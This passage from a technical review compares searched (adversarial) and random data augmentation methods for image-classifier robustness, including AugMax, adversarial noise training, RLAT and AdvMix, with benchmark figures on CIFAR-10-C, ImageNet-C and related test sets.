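|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Statistics only | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Learned parameters only | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Both (DuBN) | 46.2% | 23.1% |

At the larger radius, duplicating only the learned parameters worked as well as full DuBN, while duplicating only the statistics worked less than half as well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is learning two tasks, one for clean accuracy and one for robustness, and needs separate parameters for each. They tested only pixel attacks, so the explanation could differ for AugMax. Still, DuBN gives the network both extra parameters and separate statistics, which an AugMix network without DuBN lacks.

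### Results

Wang and colleagues report that AugMax together with DuBIN improves on the best earlier methods by up to 3.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

The gains depend on the network. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMax improved a Wide ResNet-40-2's accuracy by 1.66 points over AugMix, about half the headline figure. On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-18 reached 65.75% accuracy.

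The improvement nearly disappears on large images. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, AugMax lowered the mCE from AugMix's 83.08 to 82.56, and clean accuracy fell. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) lists an mCE of 80.6 for AugMax with the same network. That is about two points better than the original figure, so it is hard to conclude much from a gain of half a point.

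### Separating the search from the normalisation

For Wide ResNet, Wang and colleagues also tested AugMix with DuBIN, which separates the effect of DuBIN from that of the search. Adding DuBIN to AugMix cut AugMax's lead on CIFAR-10-C from 1.66 to 0.93 points. DuBIN therefore accounts for 0.73 points, or 44%, of the 1.66-point gain without any search.

With DuBN but without the instance normalisation, AugMax's gain was 0.49 points. The standard deviation across random seeds was 0.62, so retraining with a different seed could easily change a score by more than this gain. If both methods had this spread and three runs each, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.5, so a gain of 0.49 would be compatible with no effect.

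The 0.93-point gain when both methods use DuBIN is better evidence that the search contributes something, but it comes from only one network on one dataset. DuBIN could account for more or less than 44% of the larger gains elsewhere. On ImageNet-C, the whole gain is half a point of mCE, so even a small contribution from DuBIN would mean that almost none of it came from the search.

Other experiments confirm that normalisation can change corruption accuracy by several points. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, took a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes with a random augmentation, and updated its batch-normalisation statistics using eight unlabelled corrupted images. Corruption accuracy rose from 71.6% to 75.3% with no further training. The ordinary benchmark does not allow adapting to test images in this way, and AugMax does not do it, but the 3.7-point improvement is larger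 than any of AugMax's headline gains.

The equal-normalisation comparison still isn't compute-matched, because AugMax runs the classifier several extra times for each image.

### Diversity and hardness on CIFAR-100-C

The CIFAR-100-C experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave the adversary too much control covered all four combinations of random or searched operations with random or searched mixing weights. The corruption accuracies for a ResNet-18 were:

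| | Random mixing weights | Searched mixing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random operations | 62.67% (AugMix) | 64.02% (AugMax) |
| Searched operations | 56.89% | 38.65% |

Standard training scored 48.46%. AugMix's random variety therefore gained 14.2 points over standard training, and searching the weights gained another 1.35.

Searching the weights improves accuracy only when the operations are random. When the operations are also searched, it lowers accuracy by 18 points. Searching the operations lowers accuracy by almost 6 points with random weights and by 25 points with searched weights.

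Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that robustness needs both diversity and hardness. Harder training images are not always better, since the adversary with the most control produced a classifier almost ten points worse than standard training. The figures are weaker evidence that hardness is as important as diversity, because most of the gain was achieved without any search and hardness added little.

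It is also unclear whether the searched operations failed because they lacked diversity or because they were too strong. An adversary that controls the strength of an operation can raise the loss by increasing it until the object is hard to recognise, and the exact search of Blaas and colleagues mostly chose the highest strengths. AugMax can't do this because its result is always an average of the original and three randomly altered images, so the random draws limit how hard the object can be to recognise. Training with random operations at the highest strengths would help to separate the two explanations, because it would keep the variety but remove this limit.

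Modas and colleagues ran a related experiment without any search. They trained a ResNet-18 repeatedly on CIFAR-10, scaling the strength of their random transformations from a thousandth of the default to a hundred times the default. Corruption accuracy rose with strength up to about a fifth of the default, then declined slightly. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, it peaked near the default. So the best level of difficulty depends on the dataset, and a random augmentation can be tuned to reach it. AugMax has the advantage of adjusting the difficulty for each image as the classifier improves. Testing whether this matters would require tuning AugMix's average strength too, for example by drawing $m$ so that less of the original image remains.

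AugMax scores 64.02% in this ablation but 65.75% in the main results, with the same network and dataset. The most likely reason is a different $\lambda$, the weight of the consistency loss. The main result uses 1, as the instructions for the published code confirm, while most other experiments use 10. The paper does not give the value for the ablation, so this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, changing $\lambda$ raised the score by 1.73 points, more than the 1.35 points gained from the search. AugMix also has a $\lambda$, which would need the same tuning before anyone could credit the larger gain to the searched weights.

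### Random methods that match AugMax

Two later random methods reach similar scores without searching. PRIME, from Modas and colleagues, has almost the same structure as AugMix, but its operations are random filters, smooth random pixel displacements, and random colour changes. It draws all of them from distributions chosen to be as varied as possible for a given strength and smoothness, and mixes the results with random weights.

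Vaish and colleagues kept AugMax's DuBIN network, with its two routes, but replaced the images found by search with images carrying a random wave pattern in each colour channel. They call these images adversarial, although they do not search for a high loss. They dropped the search because it takes too much computation, estimating that AugMax with five steps needs eight times the arithmetic of standard training.

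The table gives corruption accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Training | Search | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | None | 86.48% | 61.61% | Vaish and colleagues |
| AugMix | None | 88.6% | 64.9% | Modas and colleagues |
| AugMax with DuBIN | Mixing weights | 90.36% | 65.75% | Vaish and colleagues |
| AugMix and random waves, with DuBIN | None | 89.96% | 65.96% | Vaish and colleagues |
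| PRIME | None | 89.8% | 68.2% | Modas and colleagues |

The two AugMix rows use the same method and network, but they differ by more than two points on CIFAR-10-C and more than three on CIFAR-100-C. AugMax beats the weaker version by about four points on each dataset, but it beats the stronger one by only 1.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and less than one on CIFAR-100-C. The training recipes differ, so neither comparison is fair to both methods. Still, a well-trained AugMix baseline could remove most of AugMax's apparent advantage on CIFAR-100-C.

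These figures are not an independent replication of AugMax either. The CIFAR-100-C score for AugMax matches the original to two decimal places, so Vaish and colleagues probably copied it or tested the released network.

With DuBIN and the consistency loss kept, the random waves perform about as well as AugMax on both datasets. On Tiny ImageNet-C, the version that Vaish and colleagues trained without the consistency loss tied with AugMax at 38.67%. On ImageNet-C it did better than AugMax, with a corruption accuracy of 41.1% against 36.5% and an mCE of 75.0 against 80.6. This is evidence that the DuBIN framework can produce good results without a search.

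It is not a true random control, because it adds waves. These are a form of added noise, which AugMix and AugMax exclude, and they may resemble some of the test corruptions. PRIME has the same problem, since its mixtures can look much like the benchmark's noise and zoom blur. Both methods may be benefiting from training on images that resemble the test corruptions, so their results don't show that random draws would do as well as a search over AugMix's own operations.

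These results show how much the choice of operations matters. Replacing AugMix's operations with PRIME's raised CIFAR-100-C accuracy by 3.3 points in a comparison where all draws were random, while searching the weights of AugMix's own operations raised it by 1.35 points in Wang and colleagues' ablation. PRIME also added little training time, taking 1.27 times as long as standard training on the 100-class ImageNet, compared with 1.20 for AugMix.

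### Searches in other mixing methods, 2025 and 2026

Most extensions of AugMix since then have changed what goes into the mixture. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes later work as extending mixing to image style, spatial changes and frequencies. The recent work that combines mixing with a worst-case objective searches over something other than AugMix's weights.

One such method starts from mixup, which blends two different training images and their labels. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds a worst case over data distributions close to the training distribution. It tests this on three random mixing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Corruption accuracy rose in only four of the six comparisons and changed by at most 1.50 points in any of them.

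Calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, improved consistently. A standard network was badly overconfident on CIFAR-10-C, with 75.45% accuracy and an average gap of 17.56 points between confidence and accuracy. The worst-case term reduced this gap for all three mixing methods. A search could therefore be useful even where it leaves accuracy almost unchanged, but corruption accuracy and mCE do not measure this benefit.

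A second comparison is between AutoMix, which learns how to combine two images, and AdAutoMix, which trains the mixing adversarially to make the combined images harder to classify. *S²-FracMix* (2026) reports results for both with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. AdAutoMix raised clean accuracy from 80.02% to 81.55%, but corruption accuracy only from 50.75% to 51.44%. The paper's own method, which uses the most salient parts of an image to guide the mixing, reached 53.84% on corrupted images. All three are far below AugMix's 62 to 65% on the same test set, so AdAutoMix's gain of 0.69 points starts from a much lower accuracy than AugMax's gain does.

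Other work returns to searching over pixel changes. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which replaces one of the two random AugMix images in the consistency loss with a PGD example. The classifier is therefore trained to give the same answer to the original image, a random AugMix image and an attacked image. On X-ray images, this kept the network robust to noise and attacks and improved clean accuracy, but lowered accuracy under attack somewhat. Unlike AugMax, RobustAugMix keeps the mixture random and adds a separate hard image, so the search can't reduce the variety of the AugMix image. However, the search also can't find weaknesses to rotations or colour changes, because PGD only makes small changes to the pixels.

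## Searching over noise: adversarial noise training and small pixel perturbations

Noise is the simplest alteration to search over because it needs only a random number for every pixel value, with no image operations. The obvious random control is Gaussian noise with a carefully tuned strength. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared noise found by search with this control on ImageNet in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. A year later, Kireev and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with a search for tiny changes to each image, mainly on CIFAR-10.

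### Tuning the Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $\sigma=0.5$ is very heavy noise, because about a third of the draws differ from zero by more than 0.5, half the range. The program then clips any value below 0 or above 1.

Several earlier studies had found that training on noise barely improved robustness to other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found a much larger improvement with a ResNet-50 on 224 × 224 pixel images. They started from a trained network, added noise to only half of each batch, and tuned the noise level $\sigma$. The best value was about 0.5, and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%.

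Training on Gaussian noise breaks the benchmark's rule against training on any of its 15 test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues therefore also reported average accuracy on the 12 corruptions that are not noise. This rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the network had learned more than how to handle noise.

The noise strength matters a great deal. In another run, each image's $\sigma$ came from ImageNet-C's five Gaussian noise levels, which range from 0.08 to 0.38. This network did better on noise than the one trained with a single $\sigma$ of 0.5, but reached only 45.2% on the other 12 corruptions. Training on speckle noise, one of ImageNet-C's extra corruptions, which is stronger in brighter pixels, gave 46.4% on the full benchmark after only ten epochs.

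The rest of the training recipe matters too. Ford and colleagues had earlier trained an Inception-v3 network from scratch, adding noise to every image with a strength drawn between zero and a maximum. Its accuracy rose 3.9 points, from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues gained 8.6 points with the same type of network, from 41.6% to 50.2%. A search for bad noise could have looked several points better than it was if it had been compared with the weaker recipe.

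### How adversarial noise training works

Adversarial Noise Training (ANT) replaces the fixed normal distribution with one that a small neural network, the generator, learns. The generator $g_\phi$ turns Gaussian random numbers $z$ into noise, and its weights $\phi$ change to raise the classifier's loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,x+g_\phi(z),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \|g_\phi(z)\|_2=\epsilon .$$

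This adversary uses one noise distribution for the whole dataset. The generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can't tailor the noise to a particular object.

Two restrictions keep the noise generator from destroying the pictures. The first is its structure. It uses only 1×1 convolutions, which compute each output from a single pixel instead of a small neighbourhood. The generator therefore applies the same function to three random numbers at every pixel, and the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at the next. It can't produce stripes or blotches. It can only change the shape of the noise distribution, for example towards many small changes or a few large ones, and how the three colours vary together. The standard generator has four layers and 983 weights.

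The second restriction is on the length of the noise, $\|g_\phi(z)\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The program rescales every noise sample to the same length, $\epsilon = 135$. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the tuned Gaussian noise, with $\sigma=0.5$, has a length of about 194 before clipping. Clipping reduces this to about 135 on average, so the adversarial noise is as strong as the Gaussian noise.

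Noise of a fixed length can still take many forms. Changing every value by about 0.35 gives a length of 135, and so does switching 12% of the values from black to white and leaving the rest unchanged. The generator can look for the kind of noise the classifier performs worst on.

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Train a new generator against the current classifier.
2. Leave half of each batch clean. Add noise from the current generator to 30% of the images and noise from randomly chosen earlier generators to the other 20%.
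3. Update the classifier to lower the loss on this batch, and update the generator in turn to raise it.
4. Save the generator at regular intervals. After a third of an epoch, discard it and return to step 1.

The restarts keep the generator from settling on one kind of noise that is only locally the worst. Over 80 epochs they produce about 240 generators, and the learned distributions differ visibly in shape. Replaying earlier generators stops the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Rusak and colleagues report a result without replay but none without the restarts, which they call crucial.

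### Results against Gaussian noise

The search finds noise that is more harmful than Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a noise vector has to be before the classifier gets an image wrong, and took the median over the test images. For a standard ResNet-50, the median was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and about 16 with noise from a generator trained against that network.

Training on the searched noise also makes the network much harder to fool with noise. New generators needed noise of length 95.4 to fool the ANT network, compared with 31.8 for the network trained on Gaussian noise. Even with Gaussian noise, fooling the ANT network took a length of 136.7, compared with 74.8 for the other network. Yet ANT did not win easily on ImageNet-C, which suggests that hard training images are not all that matters.

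It won by 1.7 points. In the table, the noise column is an average of the rounded scores for the three noise corruptions.

| Training (ResNet-50) | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 3 noise types | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 76.1% | 49.2% | 65% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.9% | 49.4% | 58% | 47.1% |
| ANT, 1×1 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 65% | 47.7% |
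| ANT, 1×1, without replay | 75.7% | 48.9% | 58% | 46.5% |
| ANT, 3×3 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 64% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 40% | 50.4% |

About 70% of ANT's lead over training with Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.5$ comes from the three noise corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise at five weaker levels does just as well on those, without a search. On the other corruptions, ANT leads the better of the two Gaussian networks by 0.6 points. ANT does combine the advantages of both networks. A mixture of $\sigma=0.5$ and the five weaker levels might do the same, but the published results don't include one.

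The lead of 0.6 points is also fragile. Rusak and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies across repeated training runs of the classifier. They do report that accuracy without the noise corruptions ranged from 46.6% to 47.7% for generators with one to five layers. The standard four-layer generator scored highest, and training with Gaussian noise, at 47.1%, falls in the middle of that range.

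The smallest generator has one layer and 12 weights, so it can presumably only mix, stretch and shift the colours of its Gaussian input, which leaves the noise roughly Gaussian. It reached 49.5% on all corruptions and 46.6% with the noise corruptions excluded, about the same as fixed Gaussian noise. Searching over such a limited set of distributions gained nothing, which suggests that any gain from ANT comes from non-Gaussian noise.

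Without replay, ANT did worse than training on Gaussian noise, both overall and on corruptions other than noise. The search still found damaging noise, but the classifier trained on less variety. AugMax also depended on variety, since searching its mixing weights helped only while its image operations stayed random. ANT's advantage may therefore come partly from training on many different noises, which a random method could also provide. Rusak and colleagues did not test training on a variety of noise shapes chosen independently of the classifier.

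They did try a variant that trained on noise "sampled randomly" from the learned distributions. It matched normal ANT at 51.1% overall and was slightly worse on corruptions other than noise, at 47.3%. The description is too short to tell exactly what changed. If the classifier trained on learned noises in random order, with no generator adapting to it, then most of the benefit doesn't depend on searching again before every update.

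Compute probably doesn't explain the difference. The Gaussian networks trained until they stopped improving, which took 30 to 90 epochs, so more epochs would probably not have helped them much. ANT trained for 80 epochs, but the comparison is not compute-matched because ANT also trains its generators to raise the loss, which requires backpropagating through the classifier.

ANT also raised a DenseNet-121's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 42.1% to 50.3%. There is no Gaussian control for that network, so the result doesn't show whether the search mattered.

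### Noise with local patterns, and stylised images

Independent pixel noise doesn't look much like snow or rain, which form small clumps and streaks. The second version of ANT therefore replaces the 1×1 kernels in one layer of the generator with 3×3 kernels, so the noise at neighbouring pixels can be correlated. This gives the adversary more freedom, so Rusak and colleagues cut the noise length from 135 to 70 to keep the training loss about the same.

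The new patterns raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, as intended. But accuracy fell by one to three points on all four kinds of blur, and the average without noise dropped from 47.7% to 47.0%, just below the figure for Gaussian noise. A larger search space again didn't produce a better classifier, although the shorter noise could also be responsible.

Rusak and colleagues argue that the 3×3 noise is different enough from the test noise for the full score of 50.4% to be fair. Kireev and colleagues disagree, because the generator has a connection that carries its Gaussian input straight to the output, so the classifier still trains on some Gaussian noise. The 64% accuracy on the noise corruptions, about the same as for the 1×1 version, fits their objection. The average over the other 12 corruptions is therefore the safer figure for both versions.

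ANT worked better when combined with stylised images. Stylized ImageNet repaints each photograph in a randomly chosen artistic style, which changes the textures but keeps the shapes. Each training batch was 25% clean, 30% stylised and 45% noisy. With 3×3 noise, the network reached 52.6% accuracy across all corruptions and 50.6% when the noise corruptions were excluded. These were the best results in the paper, though clean accuracy fell to 74.1%.

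The paper's summary table leaves out the random control for this combination, but the detailed results include it. The control, stylised images with plain Gaussian noise, averaged about 50.5% on the 12 non-noise corruptions, practically the same as the 3×3 version of ANT and better than the 1×1 version's 49.2%. On all 15 corruptions the control reached about 51.7%, so the search again helped mainly on noise.

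MNIST-C applies a slightly different set of corruptions to small images of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise and ANT both raised a small convolutional network's accuracy on it from 86.9% to 92.4%, and they differed by at most two points on any single corruption. Rusak and colleagues tuned the noise strength for both methods, so the comparison is fair, though the benchmark is easy.

A later comparison put ANT next to AugMix and AugMax. In 2021, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 64 × 64 images of Tiny ImageNet and tested it on the 12 corruptions other than noise:

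| Training | Clean | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.64% | 24.38% |
| ANT | 61.26% | 35.30% |
| AugMix | 61.79% | 37.63% |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 62.21% | 38.66% |

AugMix, which uses no search, beats ANT by 2.3 points, much as it does on the full ImageNet. Its rotations, shifts and colour changes seem to prepare a network for blur, weather and digital corruptions better than even worst-case pixel noise does. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on tuned Gaussian noise, so it adds no evidence about how much ANT's search helps. AugMax's score again includes the effect of the extra normalisation.

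In the same figures, much of AugMax's own lead over AugMix comes from the noise corruptions. AugMax led by 1.82 points on all 15 Tiny ImageNet corruptions, but by only 1.03 points without the noise types. This implies a lead of about five points on noise, although neither method adds noise in training.

### Searching for tiny changes to each image

ANT makes a network robust to the worst noise distribution, but not to an attack on a particular image. Rusak and colleagues tested this with small attacks that use each image's gradient. The standard network kept 41.1% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the network trained on Gaussian noise and 50.1% for the ANT network. Random noise draws, like MaxUp's noisy copies, almost never point in the direction of the gradient.

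Kireev and colleagues search for that direction separately for each image, as PGD does, but take only one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)}{\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_2}.$$

Dividing the gradient by its length and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives a change in the gradient's direction with length exactly $\varepsilon$. Training with this change is called $\ell_2$ adversarial training because it limits the overall length of the change. The more common $\ell_\infty$ version limits the change to each pixel value.

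The best radius on CIFAR-10-C was 0.1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by about 0.002, or less than half a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. The test corruptions change the same images by between 0.43 (the mildest defocus blur) and 12.95 (the strongest brightness change), which is 4 to 130 times the radius. One step is enough at this radius because the loss is nearly linear over such a short distance.

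Even so, adversarial training with small pixel perturbations raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% with standard training to 83.4%, as Kireev and colleagues found in 2021. The gain depended on the perturbation radius. A radius of 0.5, common in research on attacks, gave 79.4%, and a radius of 1 gave 73.7%, slightly below standard training. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell even at the smallest radius they tried, 0.01. At the radius with the best overall accuracy, it fell from 88.5% to 77.5% on fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% on contrast.

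### Overfitting to one noise level

As a random control, a network trained with Gaussian noise on every image reached 80.5%, almost three points less than $\ell_2$ adversarial training, which searches for its perturbations. But Kireev and colleagues traced much of the weakness of Gaussian noise to $\sigma$-overfitting, in which the network adapts to one particular strength of noise.

The problem arises because a random noise vector with thousands of components has a nearly constant length, even though its individual values vary widely. For a CIFAR image, the length is about $55\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.05$, it is typically 2.77, and about 95% of noise samples have a length between 2.70 and 2.84.

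A classifier trained only on noisy images therefore sees only images at that distance from the originals. Its training data includes almost no images with noise half as strong, and no clean images. Kireev and colleagues measured the loss of such a classifier on 1,000 test images while varying the noise. The loss was lowest just below the training noise level of 0.05 and rose in both directions, so reducing the noise further made the classifier perform worse.

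Leaving half of each batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues had done, fixes the problem. It raised accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 93.2% and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, which is better than adversarial training. The share of clean images in the control's batches, which has nothing to do with searching, therefore determined whether the search scored several points above or below the control.

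The effect is stronger on larger images. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels, adding noise to every image lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, even at the best strength tested, which was only $\sigma=0.001$. Adding noise to half the images raised accuracy to 55.2% but didn't completely remove the overfitting. That network's loss had a bump at $\sigma=0.2$, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at $\sigma=0.45$.

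Adversarial training works about equally well with or without clean images in the batch. One reason Kireev and colleagues give is that its objective covers every change up to the radius, while Gaussian training covers only changes of one length. But in practice their one-step search always goes to the full radius, so it also trains on changes of a single length. The more likely reason, which they also give, is that the adversarial changes are tiny. The changed images are only 0.1 away from the originals, compared with 2.77 for Gaussian noise, so they are still almost clean.

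### Whether the comparison is fair

The CIFAR-10 runs are closely matched. All of them used the same network, trained from scratch for 150 epochs on the same schedule. Kireev and colleagues tried several strengths for each method and picked the one that did best on the test corruptions, which normally inflates a method's results. When they used the four spare corruptions instead to tune adversarial training, the best $\ell_2$ radius stayed the same.

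The larger flaw favours Gaussian noise, because it is one of the test corruptions and resembles two others. Averaging the published scores separately for noise and for the other corruptions gives a different result.

| Training (CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 variant) | All 15 corruptions | 3 noise types | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 80.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% |
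| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

On corruptions other than noise, the better random control, which leaves half the images clean, does as well as the per-image search. Adversarial training also took longer, at 1.3 hours compared with 0.8 for standard training, and adding random noise to standard training takes almost no extra time. The search's one advantage is that it reaches 81.6% on noise without training on noise.

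The tuned strengths may explain why the results are so similar. The best Gaussian setting with half the images clean was $\sigma=0.1$, and the best adversarial radius was also 0.1. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ typically moves the image by about 0.1 along any single direction, including the direction of the gradient, so both methods push the image about equally far up or down the slope of the loss. The whole noise vector has length 5.5, but the rest of it lies in directions that hardly affect the loss. The match may be a coincidence, since each value comes from a short list.

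Kireev and colleagues penalised the slope directly and reached only 78.3% on CIFAR-10-C, well below both adversarial training and Gaussian noise on half the images. Reducing the slope therefore can't explain all the benefit of those two methods, and the network must also be learning something from them about larger changes.

One searched method, AdvProp, did better on corruptions other than noise. AdvProp is the pixel-attack method that introduced dual batch normalisation. Its published scores average about 84.8% on the 12 other corruptions, mostly because accuracy on fog stayed at 88.2%. (These scores don't quite match the overall accuracy in the paper, 82.9%, so the lead could be a little smaller.) Kireev and colleagues did not train a network with the same normalisation and Gaussian noise in place of the attack, so, as with AugMax, much of the gain could come from the normalisation.

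On ImageNet-100, the pixel search barely helped. The $\ell_2$ version reached 48.4%, less than a point above standard training and 6.8 points below the 55.2% reached by adding Gaussian noise to half the training images. The paper gives no scores by corruption type for this dataset, but the 6.8-point gap could conceivably come from noise corruptions alone. They make up a fifth of the benchmark, so this would require a 34-point lead on them, and Gaussian training improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on noise by about 31 points.

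ANT with 3×3 noise reached 57.7% in the same experiments, 2.5 points more than Gaussian noise, compared with a lead of one point in the original paper. But the ANT network started from an already trained classifier, while the Gaussian network was trained from scratch. Rusak and colleagues had found that training with Gaussian noise from scratch gives worse results than fine-tuning, so some of the 2.5 points may come from the pretrained starting point rather than the learned noise.

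### Searching inside the network

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how different two pictures look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values, though few people would notice. A perceptual distance called LPIPS compares images by what happens inside a trained network instead:

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ for the weight of that layer. On CIFAR-10-C, LPIPS tracks a standard network's error rate across severities more closely than pixel distance does, except on noise.

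An adversary could search for the most damaging image within a fixed LPIPS distance, but staying within that distance is expensive, because every check means running a network. Kireev and colleagues avoid this with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, or RLAT. It changes the activations directly and drops the requirement that some real image should produce them. With a single layer, where $h$ is the rest of the network after $\phi$, the search becomes

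$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\,y\big).$$

This has the same form as an ordinary pixel attack, with $\phi(x)$ in place of the image. Each training update then takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards to find how the loss changes with the image itself and with the activations at five chosen layers.
3. At each of these six places, prepare a small change in the direction that raises the loss, with a size that depends on the layer's depth and number of activations.
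4. Run the image through again with all the changes added, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

RLAT stretches the idea of augmentation, because there may be no altered image that would cause these activations. But it trained on CIFAR-10 in 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier method that searches for actual images under the perceptual distance. Fast PAT approximates the true worst case more closely, but here too that did not make the classifier more robust. Its corruption accuracy was lower than RLAT's, at 80.6% in one of the paper's tables and 82.4% in another.

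RLAT alone improves only slightly on $\ell_2$ adversarial training. It reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 points higher, and 48.8% on ImageNet-100, 0.4 points higher. The CIFAR-10 gain is probably real, since three repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Most of that gain came from the noise corruptions; on the other 12, RLAT averaged 84.0%, about the same as both $\ell_2$ adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise on half the images.

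It is more useful as an addition to other augmentations:

| Base method | Test set | Alone | With RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment (CAE images only) | CIFAR-10-C | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| AugMix without consistency loss | CIFAR-10-C | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | CIFAR-10-C | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| AugMix without consistency loss | ImageNet-100-C | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | ImageNet-100-C | 59.3% | 61.1% |
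| Stylised images | ImageNet-100-C | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| ANT, 3×3 | ImageNet-100-C | 57.7% | 58.3% |

Accuracy rose in all seven cases, which is more consistent than most results for worst-case augmentation. However, Kireev and colleagues tried several strengths of RLAT in each case and kept the best, while they apparently did not choose among several versions of the base methods. With a spread of 0.2 points between runs, choosing the best of six would add only about a quarter of a point by luck. That can't explain gains of one or two points, though it makes the two gains of 0.6 less certain.

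Most of the benefit of RLAT can be had without searching inside the network. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix with the $\ell_2$ pixel search reached 88.3% accuracy, against 88.5% with RLAT. Adding the consistency loss raised these to 89.0% and 89.6%. The consistency loss alone, which involves no search, improved AugMix as much as RLAT did on CIFAR-10-C and far more on ImageNet-100-C.

These experiments also lack a random control. AugMix deliberately leaves out noise, and small adversarial changes help most against noise, so RLAT may help AugMix by making up for that omission. Adding Gaussian noise to half of AugMix's images, or random changes of the same size as RLAT's to the activations, would test this, but Kireev and colleagues report neither experiment. Their results for ANT fit this explanation, since ANT already trains on noise and gained only 0.6 points from RLAT. However, training on stylised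 images gained no more, although those images contain no added noise, so there must be other reasons why RLAT helps some methods more than others.

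## Searching over image generators: adversarial mixing and AdversarialAugment

Real photographs vary in many ways that noise and tiny pixel changes don't reproduce, such as shifts in lighting or loss of fine texture. Neural networks that generate images can produce these effects. In adversarial mixing, an adversary changes the code that the network turns into an image, while in AdversarialAugment it keeps the input fixed and changes the network's weights.

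### Adversarial mixing

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, search over the codes of StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. Different parts of the code control different scales. In a portrait, the coarse part sets features such as the pose, while the fine part mostly sets the colours. Their method, AdvMix, assumes that the fine part is irrelevant to the label and lets the adversary change only that part. (*When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (2021) uses the same name for an unrelated method that learns to mix randomly augmented images.)

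If $z_\parallel$ is the part of the code that may matter to the label, $\tilde z_\perp$ is a replacement for the rest, and $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator, the inner maximisation is

$$\max_{\tilde z_\perp}\;L\big(\theta,\,\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp),\,y\big).$$

In the published code, the search works like this:

1. Find a code for the training image. The program starts from an average code and adjusts it for 2,000 steps until the generator reproduces the image. This happens once, before the classifier trains.
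2. Draw a random fine part and combine it with the image's own coarse part.
3. Take seven gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, moving each number in the fine part by at most 0.03.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 five times from different random draws, and train the classifier on the variant with the highest loss.

The random control, RandMix, draws one random fine part and uses the resulting image unchanged. It therefore lacks both AdvMix's gradient steps and its choice among five draws. MaxUp makes the same kind of choice without gradients. Since the gradient steps stay close to their random starting point, the choice among draws could account for much of any difference between AdvMix and RandMix.

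### Coloured digits

Gowal and colleagues first compared RandMix and AdvMix on handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit tends to have its own colour, so a classifier can learn the colours instead of the shapes. The test images have random colours. Recolouring the training digits removes this shortcut, and both methods do this well. A small convolutional network reached 99.11% accuracy with RandMix and 99.19% with AdvMix.

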